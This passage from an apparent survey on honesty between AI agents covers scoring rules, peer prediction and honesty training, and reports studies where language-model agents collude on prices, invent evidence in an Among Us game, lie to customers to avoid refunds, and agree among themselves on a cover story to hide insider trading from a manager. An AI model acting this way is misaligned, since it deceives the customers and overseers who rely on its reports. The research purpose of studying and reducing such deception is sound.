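Agents that don't communicate with one another lose qualifications too. Reviews by a language model found that each of the 20 isolated Opus and Sol agents had left out at least one qualification that its research assistants had reported. A message board spreads the stronger version of a claim to more readers, though one of them can also correct it. Fayaz and colleagues suggest attaching the source and time period to every shared claim. An agent that saw "attack in March" beside the Kuwait report would have been less likely to make a mistake.

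### Effects on wording and on trades

Two agents that buy the same stock may have copied each other or read the same news. For example, every isolated Opus agent bought shares in the chipmaker TSM without seeing any posts. To separate the two explanations, Fayaz and colleagues used the order in which the platform started the agents each morning. This order changed daily and was unrelated to the agents' earlier results.

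Two agents that started less than a minute apart couldn't see each other's new posts, but when they started much further apart, the later one could nearly always see the earlier one's post. The later agent reused a new phrase of at least eight words from the earlier agent's post 6.8 percentage points more often when it could see the post (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 11.8). Pairs that couldn't see each other's posts still shared a new phrase in 14% of cases, because they worked from the same research results or templates.

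The researchers then made the same comparison for orders in the same stock and direction, and subtracted any difference that start times made in the isolated groups. The estimated effect of seeing a post was 2.4 points, with an interval from −4.1 to 9.3. They therefore detected no effect on that morning's trades, but the interval includes an effect as large as the one on wording.

Messages may have influenced trades more slowly. On 2 October, an Opus agent on the collaborative board posted a rule for halving its holding in a semiconductor fund if the fund lagged the market in a particular way. Five others restated the rule within 80 minutes, and all ten agents on the board had it in their reasoning or saved notes before trading began on 5 October. Only one Opus agent outside the group used it. But agents can reach the same rule independently. Nine of the ten agents on Opus's competitive board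 chose the same warning level for risky corporate debt, although no post there had mentioned it.

Sharing can also be bad for a group whose members are all candid. In DeepSeek's isolated group, any two accounts had on average 14% of their money in the same stocks, excluding SPY, compared with 30% to 40% in the groups that communicated. The two groups with the lowest returns, one from DeepSeek and one from Grok, each lost more than $17,000 on semiconductor stocks, and every member had traded them. These losses show how much a group can lose when its members act on the same idea, but they come from single groups in a single week, so they don't show that communication lowers returns.

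### Candour between sellers

In the trading groups, mostly the account owners could gain or lose from the agents' candour. When sellers are candid with one another, their customers may pay higher prices. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 with a Bertrand game, in which firms compete by setting prices. Three to eight sellers paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. Normally, each seller would try to undercut the others, which pushes prices down towards cost.

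When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one pointed out that they all paid a wholesale price of 10 and that a price war would destroy everyone's margin. It offered to coordinate which seller would serve which part of the market. By the third round, the sellers had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

The remark about the wholesale price was accurate and relevant, and the offer to coordinate appears to have been sincere. Training these agents to be more honest with one another would probably have made the agreement easier to reach. So whether honesty between agents is desirable depends on who else the resulting actions affect. Removing the private channel didn't solve the problem, because the sellers then read the public listings and matched one another's prices to the penny.

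But agents that agree in words may not act on the agreement. Tran and Yu argue that a cartel exists only if its members punish one that cheats, and they test for this punishment. They copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to deviate for a single period, and compare how its rivals behave in the copy and in the original. They tried this on traders that used an untrained Qwen3-8B model and could send one message per period. Between 79% and 84% of the messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat, and no trader responded to a deviation.

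The Qwen3-8B result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because Qwen3-8B is a small model and was trading an asset rather than setting prices. Anthropic describes the sellers' agreement but reports no test of what happened when one of them broke it. Someone who read only the Qwen traders' messages would have suspected a cartel, but nobody was enforcing one. In Anthropic's game without a private channel, the prices matched exactly even though there were no messages to read.

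## Rewarding messages for their accuracy

The sellers and traders in these studies pursued profits and usually faced no direct penalty for false messages. A designer who wants accurate messages can reward accuracy itself, most simply by comparing each message with what turns out to be true. If the truth never becomes known once the agents are in use, the designer can reward senders in training for moving receivers' beliefs towards the truth, or compare several agents' reports with one another.

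### Scoring a forecast against the outcome

Suppose a defender reports a probability *r* that a host is compromised, and an inspection later establishes the truth. The quadratic score is −(r − x)², where *x* is 1 if the host is compromised and 0 if it is clean. If the defender believes the probability is 0.7 and reports 0.7, its expected score is

−(0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = −0.21

If it reports 0.9 instead, it expects −(0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9²) = −0.25. In general, a defender with belief *p* expects

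−p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The forecaster's report doesn't affect the first term, and the second term is zero only when r = p. The quadratic score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning the forecaster expects the highest score when it reports its real belief.

Another proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster whose belief is 0.7 has an expected score of −0.61 for reporting 0.7 and −0.76 for reporting 0.9. This rule punishes confident mistakes more heavily, and its penalty has no upper limit.

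A proper score also gives the defender a reason to find out more. In the network where one host in five is compromised and the scanner catches nine intrusions in ten with no false alarms, a defender that doesn't scan does best to report 0.2 for every host, with an expected score of −0.16. Scanning raises the expected score to about −0.02, so it is worthwhile if the penalty for scanning is less than 0.14 per host. An agent that only has to be honest could avoid bad news by not looking for it, but under a proper score this would lower its reward.

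### When the sender has a stake in the receiver's belief

Suppose the defender also gains *c* times whatever probability it reports, perhaps because higher reported risks bring it more computing resources. Its expected reward is now

−p(1 − p) − (r − p)² + cr

This is highest when −2(r − p) + c = 0, so the best report is

r = p + c/2

or 1 if that is lower. With c = 0.2 and a belief of 0.7, the defender reports 0.8. It loses 0.01 of its expected score but gains 0.02 from the higher report.

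The exaggeration is milder than with cheap talk. A receiver that knows about the stake can subtract 0.1 from each report and recover the defender's belief. The defender then has no reason to add a further 0.1, because each extra step away from its belief lowers its score by more than the last. In the Crawford–Sobel model, messages don't directly affect the sender's payoff, and the receiver can't recover the sender's exact belief. Here it can, except near the top of the scale, where several beliefs lead to the same report. But an engineer who takes the reports literally will think the risks are higher than the defender does.

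A designer can reduce the exaggeration by giving the score more weight. If the score counts ten times as much, the defender adds only 0.01, though it never stops exaggerating completely. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes a more exact remedy for experts who care about the decision their forecast will influence. The remedy is a "compensation rule", a payment that combines with the expert's own interest to produce a proper score. Here, the designer would deduct 0.2 times the report. This removes the exaggeration completely only if the designer knows the stake. If the stake is really 0.3, the defender still exaggerates by 0.05.

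A sender that cares about a yes-or-no decision may distort some reports badly and make others honestly. The receiver in the earlier example loses 5 points for leaving a compromised host running and 1 for isolating a clean one, so it should isolate a host if the probability of a compromise is above one in six. Suppose the sender earns the quadratic score, plus 0.1 if the host stays up. If it believes the probability is 0.4, it can report just under 0.167, which lowers its expected score by about 0.054 but gains it the extra 0.1. It does this for every belief between 0.167 and about 0.48, and reports higher beliefs honestly. A trusting receiver would therefore leave hosts running even when the sender thinks there is a nearly 50% chance that they are compromised. The designer can remove the incentive by also giving the sender 0.1 whenever the receiver isolates a host, so that the sender gets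 the 0.1 whatever the receiver decides.

All of these rewards require someone to establish the truth. If an inspection missed some intrusions, the rewards would favour an agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict, like the imitator Friedl and colleagues describe.

### Rewarding a sender for what receivers come to believe

In a simulation, the designer knows the state even when the agents don't, and can reward a sender if its messages bring the receivers closer to the truth. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu and Xia, 2025) does this with a version of the game *Among Us*. Four "crewmates" carry out tasks in a grid of rooms while one "imposter" tries to kill them. Only the imposter knows who the imposter is. When a player reports a body, the survivors discuss who is responsible, each speaking twice, and then vote on whom to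 eject. The crewmates win if they eject the imposter or finish their tasks.

All the players are small language models with 1.5 billion parameters. The crewmates earn the ordinary reward for winning and completing tasks, and they also train separately on listening and speaking.

1. Before the discussion and after each message, the system records the probability that each living crewmate would vote for each player.
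2. For listening, training raises the probability that a crewmate gives to the true imposter. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so this is the logarithmic score.
3. For speaking, the system adds up the probabilities that all living crewmates give to the true imposter. The speaker's reward is the change in this total since the previous survey.
4. The imposter's speaking reward has the opposite sign, so it gains when the crewmates become less likely to suspect it.

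Suppose three living crewmates assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 to the true imposter, and after a message these rise to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3. The total goes from 0.9 to 1.4, so the speaker earns 0.5. The speaker gets this reward immediately, whereas the reward for winning comes only at the end of the game and doesn't show which message helped.

The crewmates with both additions won twice as often as crewmates trained only on the ordinary reward. Untrained models won less than 20% of games, even with seven billion parameters. Most of the improvement came from listening, and the speaking reward added relatively little. Sarkar and colleagues then trained imposters and crewmates against each other repeatedly, and the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56% across three training runs.

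The crewmates also learned to make up evidence. In one sample game, a crewmate put the body in the wrong room and said the victim was a player who was in fact alive and spoke next. It accused the real imposter, and the others voted that player out. The speaking reward depends only on the change in belief, so a false story that exposes the imposter gets the same reward as a true one with the same effect. Sarkar and colleagues consider this behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game. They also note that small models recall events poorly, so some false statements may have been mistakes.

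The formula itself encourages overstatement. Suppose there are two suspects, Red and Green, and the speaker is 70% sure that Red is the imposter. If it persuades a listener to give Red a probability *r*, its expected reward from that listener, apart from a constant, is

0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r

This is highest when r = 1, so the speaker does best by making the listener certain. If the reward were the change in the listener's logarithmic score, the speaker would do best by bringing the listener to 70%, its own level of confidence. That would remove the incentive to overstate the case against Red, but the speaker would still earn the full reward for inventing a sighting that moved the listener to exactly 70%.

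A reward for the right belief can also produce a code that works only among agents trained together. When all the crewmates learned at once, they sometimes stopped speaking during discussions. Only the imposter spoke, so the crewmates voted it out and at first won almost every game. An imposter that knew the code could have stayed silent too. To prevent such codes, Sarkar and colleagues froze one crewmate's policy so that it couldn't adapt to the others' new habits. They also had to penalise agents for departing from the original language model, because the agents otherwise drifted into random text.

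### Paying for agreement when nobody knows the truth

Peer prediction is an alternative when even the designer doesn't know the state. It rewards each report based on its statistical relationship to other agents' reports.

Suppose two sensors examine the same host, which is equally likely to be clean or compromised. Each sensor is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If both report what they detect, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A reward of 1 for agreement then gives each an average of 0.68 for honest reporting. But if both always write "clean", they agree every time and receive 1.

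The designer can subtract the rate at which the sensors agree about unrelated cases, for example by comparing one sensor's report on this host with the other's report on a different host. Honest sensors agree about different hosts half the time, so they earn 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. Sensors that always write "clean" agree every time, whether the hosts are the same or different, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0.

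| What the sensors do | Agreement on the same host | Agreement on different hosts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report what they see | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always write "clean" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One reports what it sees, the other reverses | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Both reverse every report | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both write "compromised" if the host's address is odd | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

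A sensor that expects the other to be honest loses by lying, so honesty is an equilibrium. Both sensors reversing every report is also an equilibrium, with the same reward, because a statistical comparison can't detect that they have swapped the meanings of their words. The last row is worse for the designer because, if half the addresses are odd, the sensors earn far more by reporting the address than by reporting what they know about intrusions. Theorems about peer prediction usually rule this out by assuming that an agent can report only on its private signal.

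### Truthful Self-Play

In *Truthful Self-Play*, Ohsawa (2023) applied peer prediction to neural networks that learn to communicate while pursuing separate rewards. In self-play, all the agents train together using copies of the same network. Ohsawa defines a message as truthful if it equals the sender's internal state, which is the set of numbers its network uses to summarise what it has observed.

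A one-bit game shows the problem and the remedy. Two agents guess a state that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each agent sees the state with probability λ and otherwise sees nothing. Both send a message and then guess. If both guess correctly, each earns *c*. If only one is correct, it earns 1 and the other loses 1. If both are wrong, they earn nothing.

When *c* is less than 1, an agent that knows the state prefers the other agent to be wrong, and agents trained by ordinary self-play learn to send the false bit. To counter this, Ohsawa transfers β from the sender to the receiver if the receiver's guess contradicts the sender's message. A sender that lies then either misleads the receiver or loses β.

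- If the receiver hasn't seen the state, which has probability 1 − λ, it believes the lie and guesses wrongly. The sender gains 1 − c.
- If the receiver has seen the state, which has probability λ, it guesses correctly and so contradicts the message. The sender loses β.

Lying doesn't pay if λβ > (1 − λ)(1 − c), or

β > (1 − c)(1 − λ)/λ

With c = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, any β above 0.125 is enough to deter lying, and honesty raises the agents' combined reward from 0.65 to 0.97. If each agent sees the state only 20% of the time, β has to exceed 2. The sender is not penalized when the receiver believes a lie, because the receiver then acts as though the message were true. The transfer deters lying only because the sender can't tell which receivers already know the answer.

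The general method extends this to many agents and more complex messages. After the agents act, the system calculates how likely the shared policy would have been to choose another agent's action given only the sender's message. The sender's score is the logarithm of this probability. The system then subtracts the average score from each score, so that these extra rewards sum to zero across the agents. Finally, it multiplies them by β and adds them to the ordinary rewards in training.

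Ohsawa's main theorem is that training converges to the highest possible total reward if β exceeds the maximum ordinary reward that an agent could gain for each unit of score it gives up. The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The agents share a policy and therefore interpret messages in the same way, and their rewards are symmetric, so exchanging two agents changes nothing. A buyer and a seller with different owners would meet neither condition. The proof also assumes that the combined objective has a single peak, which is rarely true of neural networks, so it doesn't guarantee this result for the networks in the experiments.

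Those experiments used IC3Net, the method in which each agent has a gate that controls when it shares information. In the hunting game, predators that reach the prey divide a reward, so each has a reason to mislead the others. Cars at a junction have to avoid collisions, and units in the strategy game StarCraft have to find or fight an enemy. The table shows average losses, where lower is better, with their standard deviations.

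| Task | IC3Net | IC3Net with Truthful Self-Play |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting, 3 predators | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 0.69 ± 0.14 |
| Hunting, 5 predators | 2.44 ± 0.18 | 2.34 ± 0.21 |
| Junction, 5 cars | 4.35 ± 0.72 | 3.93 ± 1.46 |
| Junction, 10 cars | 17.54 ± 6.44 | 12.83 ± 2.50 |
| Junction, 20 cars | 216.31 ± 131.7 | 132.60 ± 17.91 |
| StarCraft, exploration | 2.28 ± 1.43 | 1.36 ± 0.11 |
| StarCraft, combat | 3.82 ± 0.39 | 1.72 ± 1.55 |

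The average improved in every task, but Ohsawa ran each experiment only three times, and in five of the seven tasks the improvement is smaller than the larger standard deviation. He also tried four values of β and kept the best, 10, instead of calculating the value that the theorem requires. The gain is clearest with three predators, the only task for which he reports how often messages matched the sender's internal state. They matched more often with the new reward. For the other tasks, the evidence of honesty is indirect, because agents can score better for other reasons.

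### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to train a language model without giving the model or its evaluator the right answers. Several models answer the same question, and a separate "expert" model, which can be much weaker, compares the answers.

1. The expert estimates how probable one model's answer, the target, is on its own.
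2. It makes the estimate again after reading another model's answer, the source.
3. The source earns log Pr(target given source) − log Pr(target).
4. The system repeats this for every pair of answers and adds up each model's scores.

If the source's answer raises the probability of the target from 0.2 to 0.5, the source earns log 2.5, or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the source earns −0.69. Subtracting the first estimate has the same purpose as subtracting agreement on unrelated hosts, because an answer that fits every question doesn't help the expert predict anything.

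Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then used four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, to answer questions on subjects from mathematics to law. The expert had only 135 million parameters. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question and used 120,000 such pairs to train the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring answer. This restored most of the lost accuracy, and it worked better than asking a model with seven billion parameters to judge the answers directly.

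The result is encouraging, but the researchers measured whether answers were correct, not whether the model believed them. The model could presumably answer many of the questions correctly before it learned to deceive, so the training probably led it to give those answers again. When Qiu and colleagues gave the same training to a model that had not learned to deceive, its accuracy hardly changed.

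They also found that weak experts often detected deception better than strong ones. Their explanation is that a strong expert can work out the answer alone, whereas a weak one depends on the source, so a misleading source damages its predictions more. But the pattern was uneven. An expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest version of a three-billion-parameter model above the deceptive version on 80% of questions. When that three-billion-parameter model was the expert for a larger model from the same family, the honest version scored higher only 44% of the time. In another test, scores from a seven-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of −0.16 with correctness, compared with 0.24 for direct judgements from a model of that size. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing possible experts on questions with known answers, which seems essential given these results.

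Peer prediction also needs enough honest peers. With four participants and a seven-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive models scored lower than the honest ones when one of the four was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a weaker expert, the honest models still scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. The two theorems in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* cover only the case where one participant might lie and the others remain honest.

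The first of these theorems shows that if all the models share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher reward. The second drops this assumption but requires many participants and experts. Even with small disagreements and only four possible answers, its formula can give a figure of about 700 of each. The training experiment used four participants and one expert. The formula gives a sufficient number, and far fewer may be enough, but the evidence that the method works with four models comes from the experiment rather than the theorem.

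The models in these experiments answered exam questions separately and had no stake in what a reader did next, unlike the defender, which gains when a coordinator believes its reports. If the models had such a stake, the peer-prediction reward would have to outweigh it, as in the one-bit game.

### A reward divided between truth and conformity

Agents may value agreement for its own sake, as well as accuracy. Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, using populations of up to 1,000 neural-network agents. They wanted to model how opinions spread among people, but their setup also shows what happens when designers reward agents partly for agreement.

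A hidden state is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Some or all of the agents receive a noisy private signal about it, depending on the network. In each of 20 rounds, an agent guesses 0, guesses 1 or stays silent, and its neighbours see what it did. Its reward is

α × truth + (1 − α) × conformity

The truth term is 0.1 for a correct guess, −0.2 for a wrong one and 0 for silence. The conformity term is 0.1 for a match and −0.2 for a mismatch, averaged over the agent's neighbours, and is also 0 for silence. The reward depends only on the truth term when α = 1 and only on the conformity term when α = 0.

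We can work out when a false statement pays in a single round. Suppose an agent believes with probability *p* that the state is 1, and expects a share *m* of its neighbours to guess 1 while the rest guess 0. Its expected reward for guessing 1 is

0.3 × [αp + (1 − α)m] − 0.2

The quantity in brackets is a weighted average of the agent's belief and its neighbours' guesses. Guessing 1 is better than silence if this average is above two thirds, and guessing 0 is better if it is below one third. The table shows the best choice for an agent that is 90% sure the state is 1 but expects only 10% of its neighbours to guess 1.

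| Weight on truth, α | Weighted average | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.74 | Guess 1, as it believes |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | Stay silent |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | Guess 0, against its belief |

As the weight on truth, α, falls, this agent first withholds its belief and then contradicts it. If all its neighbours say 0, even an agent that is certain of 1 will say 0 when α is below one third. When α is above two thirds, no agent gains in that round by stating the opposite of what it thinks more likely.

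The simulations fit this calculation reasonably well, although the agents were learning to maximise their reward over all 20 rounds. Seier and colleagues gave each network an extra output that estimated the state from the agent's memory, and trained it separately so that it didn't affect the agent's guesses. They counted an agent as lying if it guessed the opposite of this estimate. Very few agents lied when α was above 0.5, and lying became more common as the weight on conformity increased. Liars that had a private signal tended to have one that pointed strongly away from the majority's guess, which supports the measure.

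Lying was more common in two large social-media networks, one from Bluesky and one from the US Congress's use of X, than in a network of 37 Hadza hunter-gatherers. Accuracy fell sharply when α dropped below about 0.3 in the Bluesky network and 0.45 in the Congress network. In one Bluesky simulation, the population guessed correctly although many of its members lied. The population in one Hadza simulation was wrong even though nobody lied. In a Congress simulation, most agents in one cluster believed the right answer but stated the wrong one.

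Midway through an episode, agents in the Hadza network made more correct guesses when they put some weight on conformity. Agents that put weight only on truth stay silent when their belief is between one third and two thirds, because the penalty for a wrong guess is twice the reward for a correct one. Adding weight on conformity made agents in this range more likely to guess, but it didn't increase the share of guessing agents that were right.

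Seier and colleagues faced the same problem as the two sensors that always write "clean". When they trained a fairly conforming population on the Congress network without a safeguard, the agents learned to guess 0 whatever their signals, and were right only half the time. In the main simulations, the researchers randomly swapped the meanings of 0 and 1 for each agent in each episode, so the agents couldn't agree on an answer in advance. They suggest that the link between finding the truth and coordinating without prior conventions could matter for groups of language models that treat agreement as a sign of correctness. The swap works because the two states are equally likely and otherwise interchangeable. It wouldn't suit a network where one host in five is compromised, since agents could recognise "clean" as the more common answer under any label.

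## Training language models against deception

A proper scoring rule works when a sender reports a probability that someone can later check. Language models mostly write sentences, which can mislead through what they emphasise or leave out. A seller's agent might praise a house's garden without mentioning the motorway behind it. Researchers have therefore tried to train models on examples of honest conversation, or penalise them when another model judges that they have deceived someone.

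### Imitation, preferences and penalties

Suppose a company owes a customer a refund to their bank card but would rather give store credit. An honest agent offers the card refund, while a dishonest one claims the rules allow only store credit.

In imitation training, also called supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects honest replies and adjusts the model to make each word in them more likely. The developer can also have the model generate replies and train it on only the best ones, as El and Zou did with their sales models. Either way, the training data contains only replies to imitate, with no lies marked as wrong.

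Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same message, with one marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

−log σ(β × [h − d]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here *h* is the change in the logarithm of the honest reply's probability since training began, and *d* is the same for the dishonest reply. With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the honest reply and halves that of the dishonest one, *h* − *d* is log 4 and the loss falls to 0.63. The loss depends only on this difference, so if both replies mislead, training still makes the one marked as better more likely relative to the other.

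In reinforcement learning, the model holds whole conversations and earns

task reward − λ × deception score

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a lie raises the chance of a sale worth 1 point from 20% to 40%, and a judge notices 80% of lies. Lying stops paying when 0.8λ is more than 0.2, so λ has to exceed 0.25. If the judge notices only 10% of some subtler kind of lie, that kind still pays until λ exceeds 2. A moderate penalty can therefore push a model from crude lies to subtle ones.

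### A penalty based on the listener's beliefs

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) based their penalty on what the listener ends up believing. In their main task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house, and language models play both parts. The seller knows five facts that the buyer doesn't, such as whether the house has a garage and whether the neighbourhood is quiet. Another model reads the conversation and estimates what the buyer believes about each fact.

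The belief-misalignment measure is

(distance from the truth after the conversation − distance before it) / n

where *n* is the number of messages the seller sent. With yes-or-no beliefs, the distance is the number of facts the buyer has wrong. In one example, the buyer began with two facts wrong and an honest seller corrected both in three messages, so the score was (0 − 2)/3, or about −0.67. A positive score means that the buyer ended up further from the truth.

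Measuring belief misalignment can detect misleading statements that are not literally false. In one example, a customer asked a support agent whether a laptop had a touchscreen. The agent praised its "responsive panel", and the customer wrongly concluded that it had one. A judge that looked for deceptive statements found none, but belief misalignment was high.

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 people to rate 60 dialogues from four tasks for deception, and compared the ratings with five automatic measures.

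| Measure | What it counts | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Movement of the listener's beliefs away from the truth | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | Any change in the listener's beliefs | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Messages a judge calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Messages a judge calls false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | A judge's average score from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

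With 60 dialogues, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.788 runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.87, so the ranking of the leading measures is uncertain. Deceptive regret also has an obvious flaw, since the honest seller in the example above got a high score because it changed the buyer's mind so often.

Belief misalignment measures how messages change the buyer's beliefs, not whether the messages are honest. A lie that the buyer doesn't believe scores zero, and so does silence that leaves a false belief in place. True statements can also offset a lie. Suppose the buyer wrongly thinks that the house has no garage and no basement, but knows that the street is noisy. The seller mentions the garage and basement but claims that the street is quiet. If the buyer believes all of this, they have one fact wrong instead of two, so the seller scores −0.33. Complete honesty would have scored −0.67, but the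 lie may be what persuades the buyer to visit.

Some results also suggest that the measure detects more than deception. In the house task, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest, where higher scores mean more deception. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models resist the instruction to lie, and that models may overcompensate when told to be truthful. The model estimating the buyer's beliefs may also have been wrong often. Either way, telling a model to be honest was not a reliable alternative to training it.

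### Less deception, but fewer successful sales

Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on about 9,700 pairs of house-showing dialogues and tested it on 2,400 others. KTO, in the table, is a method related to preference training that uses single replies labelled good or bad. REINFORCE and PPO are reinforcement-learning methods, and PPO limits the size of each update.

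| Training | Task reward | Belief misalignment, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| The developer's standard instruction training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, to raise task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, to reduce misalignment | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| REINFORCE, to reduce misalignment | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO, to reduce misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

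The researchers report that PPO reduced deception by 77.6% relative to the instruction-trained model (0.11 versus 0.49), and by 74% relative to the base model from which training started.

The score measures how far the buyer's beliefs moved from the truth, so neither figure means that the model told three-quarters fewer lies. Before rescaling, zero means that the buyer's beliefs ended up neither closer to the truth nor further from it. Abdulhai and colleagues say that raw scores in this task generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If they stretched that range evenly onto a scale from 0 to 1, zero would become about 0.67. The untrained model's 0.42 would then mean that it usually left buyers better informed, and PPO would have made the seller much more informative still.

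PPO also lowered the task reward by nearly a quarter, from 0.52 to 0.40, although Abdulhai and colleagues describe the drop as not significant. Training for honesty may not be the only cause, because KTO produced the same low reward even when it was used to raise task reward. Imitating filtered dialogues achieved more than half of PPO's reduction in misalignment with no loss of task reward, so a developer who can't accept fewer sales might prefer that method.

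### Checking that the agent knew the truth

Abdulhai and colleagues gave the seller the facts, but a model can misread its instructions and make a false statement by mistake. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduced a test, KnownLieBench, that first checks what the model knows. The test has 112 customer-service cases, from airline refunds to debt collection, and in 64 of them the customer is entitled to the outcome the company would rather avoid.

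1. The researchers give the model the policy, the customer's record and the request. They tell it that nothing is at stake and ask what the customer is entitled to. They score only the cases that it gets right.
2. They then add a private note about the company's interests. In the refund cases, it tells the agent to avoid paying cash "by any means available", but doesn't mention lying.
3. The agent talks to a simulated customer, who can look up the policy, and finishes by granting or refusing the remedy.
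4. A judge model, GPT-5.1, looks for false claims. A claim counts as a lie only if the judge can quote the agent's exact words.

The note comes close to permitting lies, but models responded to it very differently. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lied in under 2% of the scored cases, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half. When the researchers replaced the note with an instruction to follow the policy accurately, no reported model lied in more than 2.1% of cases. Most of the false claims therefore came from the incentive rather than confusion.

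The knowledge check covers only the customer's entitlement. In about a third of the dialogues with a lie, the agent mentioned the correct remedy at some point, so the lie may have concerned something else, such as an invented fee. Excluding these dialogues lowers the average rate of lying from 21.9% to 14.7%.

### Fewer lies after one method, more successful lies after another

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on new cases from the same eight areas. They tried selecting good behaviour by the agent's final action alone, such as whether it issued the card refund, and separately by the judge's verdict on whether the agent had lied. The table covers training towards honesty, with changes calculated from unrounded figures.

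| Training method | What decided which dialogues were good | Lies before | Lies after | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Final action | 51% | 40% | −11 (−18 to −3) |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | Final action | 51% | 45% | −5 (−14 to +2) |
| Reinforcement learning | Final action | 51% | 49% | −2 (−10 to +6) |
| Imitation | Judge's verdict | 47% | 45% | −2 (−11 to +6) |
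| Preference pairs (DPO) | Judge's verdict | 47% | 46% | −1 (−10 to +7) |

Training the model to imitate dialogues that ended in the right action was the only method that clearly reduced lying, and the model still lied in two cases out of five. In one case, a customer wanted a card refund for a charging station that had arrived without its power adapter. Before training, the agent invented a rule that closing an account meant store credit, but after training it issued the refund.

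A signal based on the agent's final action, ignoring its words, reduced lying more than one based on detecting lies. This may be because an agent that has decided to pay has nothing to hide. But the intervals overlap, so the results don't establish that the final action is the better signal. The reinforcement learning also lasted only 50 steps, which is little evidence of what longer training would do.

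The researchers also measured how often lies succeeded, which in most areas meant that the customer neither detected the lie nor got the remedy. After imitation training based on the judge's verdict, the success rate rose from 41% to 76% when the aim was honesty and to 77% when it was to serve the company. Because the aim seems to have made no difference, the researchers attribute the rise to training on dialogues that the judge had graded for deception.

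The fall in lying from 51% to 40% and the rise in the success rate of lies from 41% to about 77% come from separate training runs, so they do not show that the model that lied less also lied more successfully. The researchers also measured the success rates in conversations without the company's private note. In the run that reduced lying to 40%, the success rate rose by 14 points, with an interval of −12 to +38. Preference training based on the final action lowered the success rate from 48% to 16%. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether honesty training leaves behind the lies that are hardest to detect, but it is still a good reason to count successful lies as well as total lies.

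Training the model towards the company's interests did not clearly increase lying, unlike training with some of the profit rewards for bargaining and selling. But the model had few examples to learn from, because only 10% of its original dialogues ended as the company wanted.

### Groups that agree on a cover story

These customer-service agents worked alone. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied both single agents and groups of three in a simulated investment firm. In each group, one agent gathers information, another recommends a strategy, and the third decides whether to trade and reports to a manager. Public analysis favours holding a company's shares, but a private tip reveals that the company is about to announce a merger.

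The researchers recorded whether the agents traded on the tip, whether they hid the reason in their report, and whether they kept hiding it when the manager asked directly. They call all three together persistent deception. They tested seven models with four sets of instructions, from "ethical" to "ruthless", under five kinds of pressure:

- Existential pressure: if the firm misses its target, it may lay off staff, shut down and delete the agents.
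- High detection risk: regulators are watching closely.
- Low detection risk: others have made similar trades without consequences.
- Strong prior refusal: the agents have already rejected the tip on ethical and legal grounds.
- Weak prior refusal: they have rejected it only for fear of punishment.

Before any honesty training, persistent deception occurred in 31.0% of runs with one agent and 62.2% of runs with groups. The gap arose mainly because groups traded on the tip more often, in 68.2% of runs compared with 35.4% for single agents. Both hid about 91% of their trades in the first report.

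The agents in these groups could be candid with one another while deceiving the manager. In one run, the members of a Gemma-3-27B group privately discussed the tip, agreed to "deny, deny, deny", and then told the manager the merger had been a complete surprise. A reward for honest messages within the group would not have prevented this.

### Honesty training followed by distillation

Onyame and colleagues developed a two-stage method called PACT and used a general honesty dataset with no examples of insider trading. Some of the dataset's examples train a model to disclose harmful or deceptive instructions, and others train it to admit earlier dishonesty.

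1. The smallest model in each family learns to imitate 10,000 honest replies. It becomes the teacher, and the researchers then freeze it.
2. The model they want to improve, the student, imitates the same 10,000 replies.
3. The student writes its own replies to about 9,800 other prompts.
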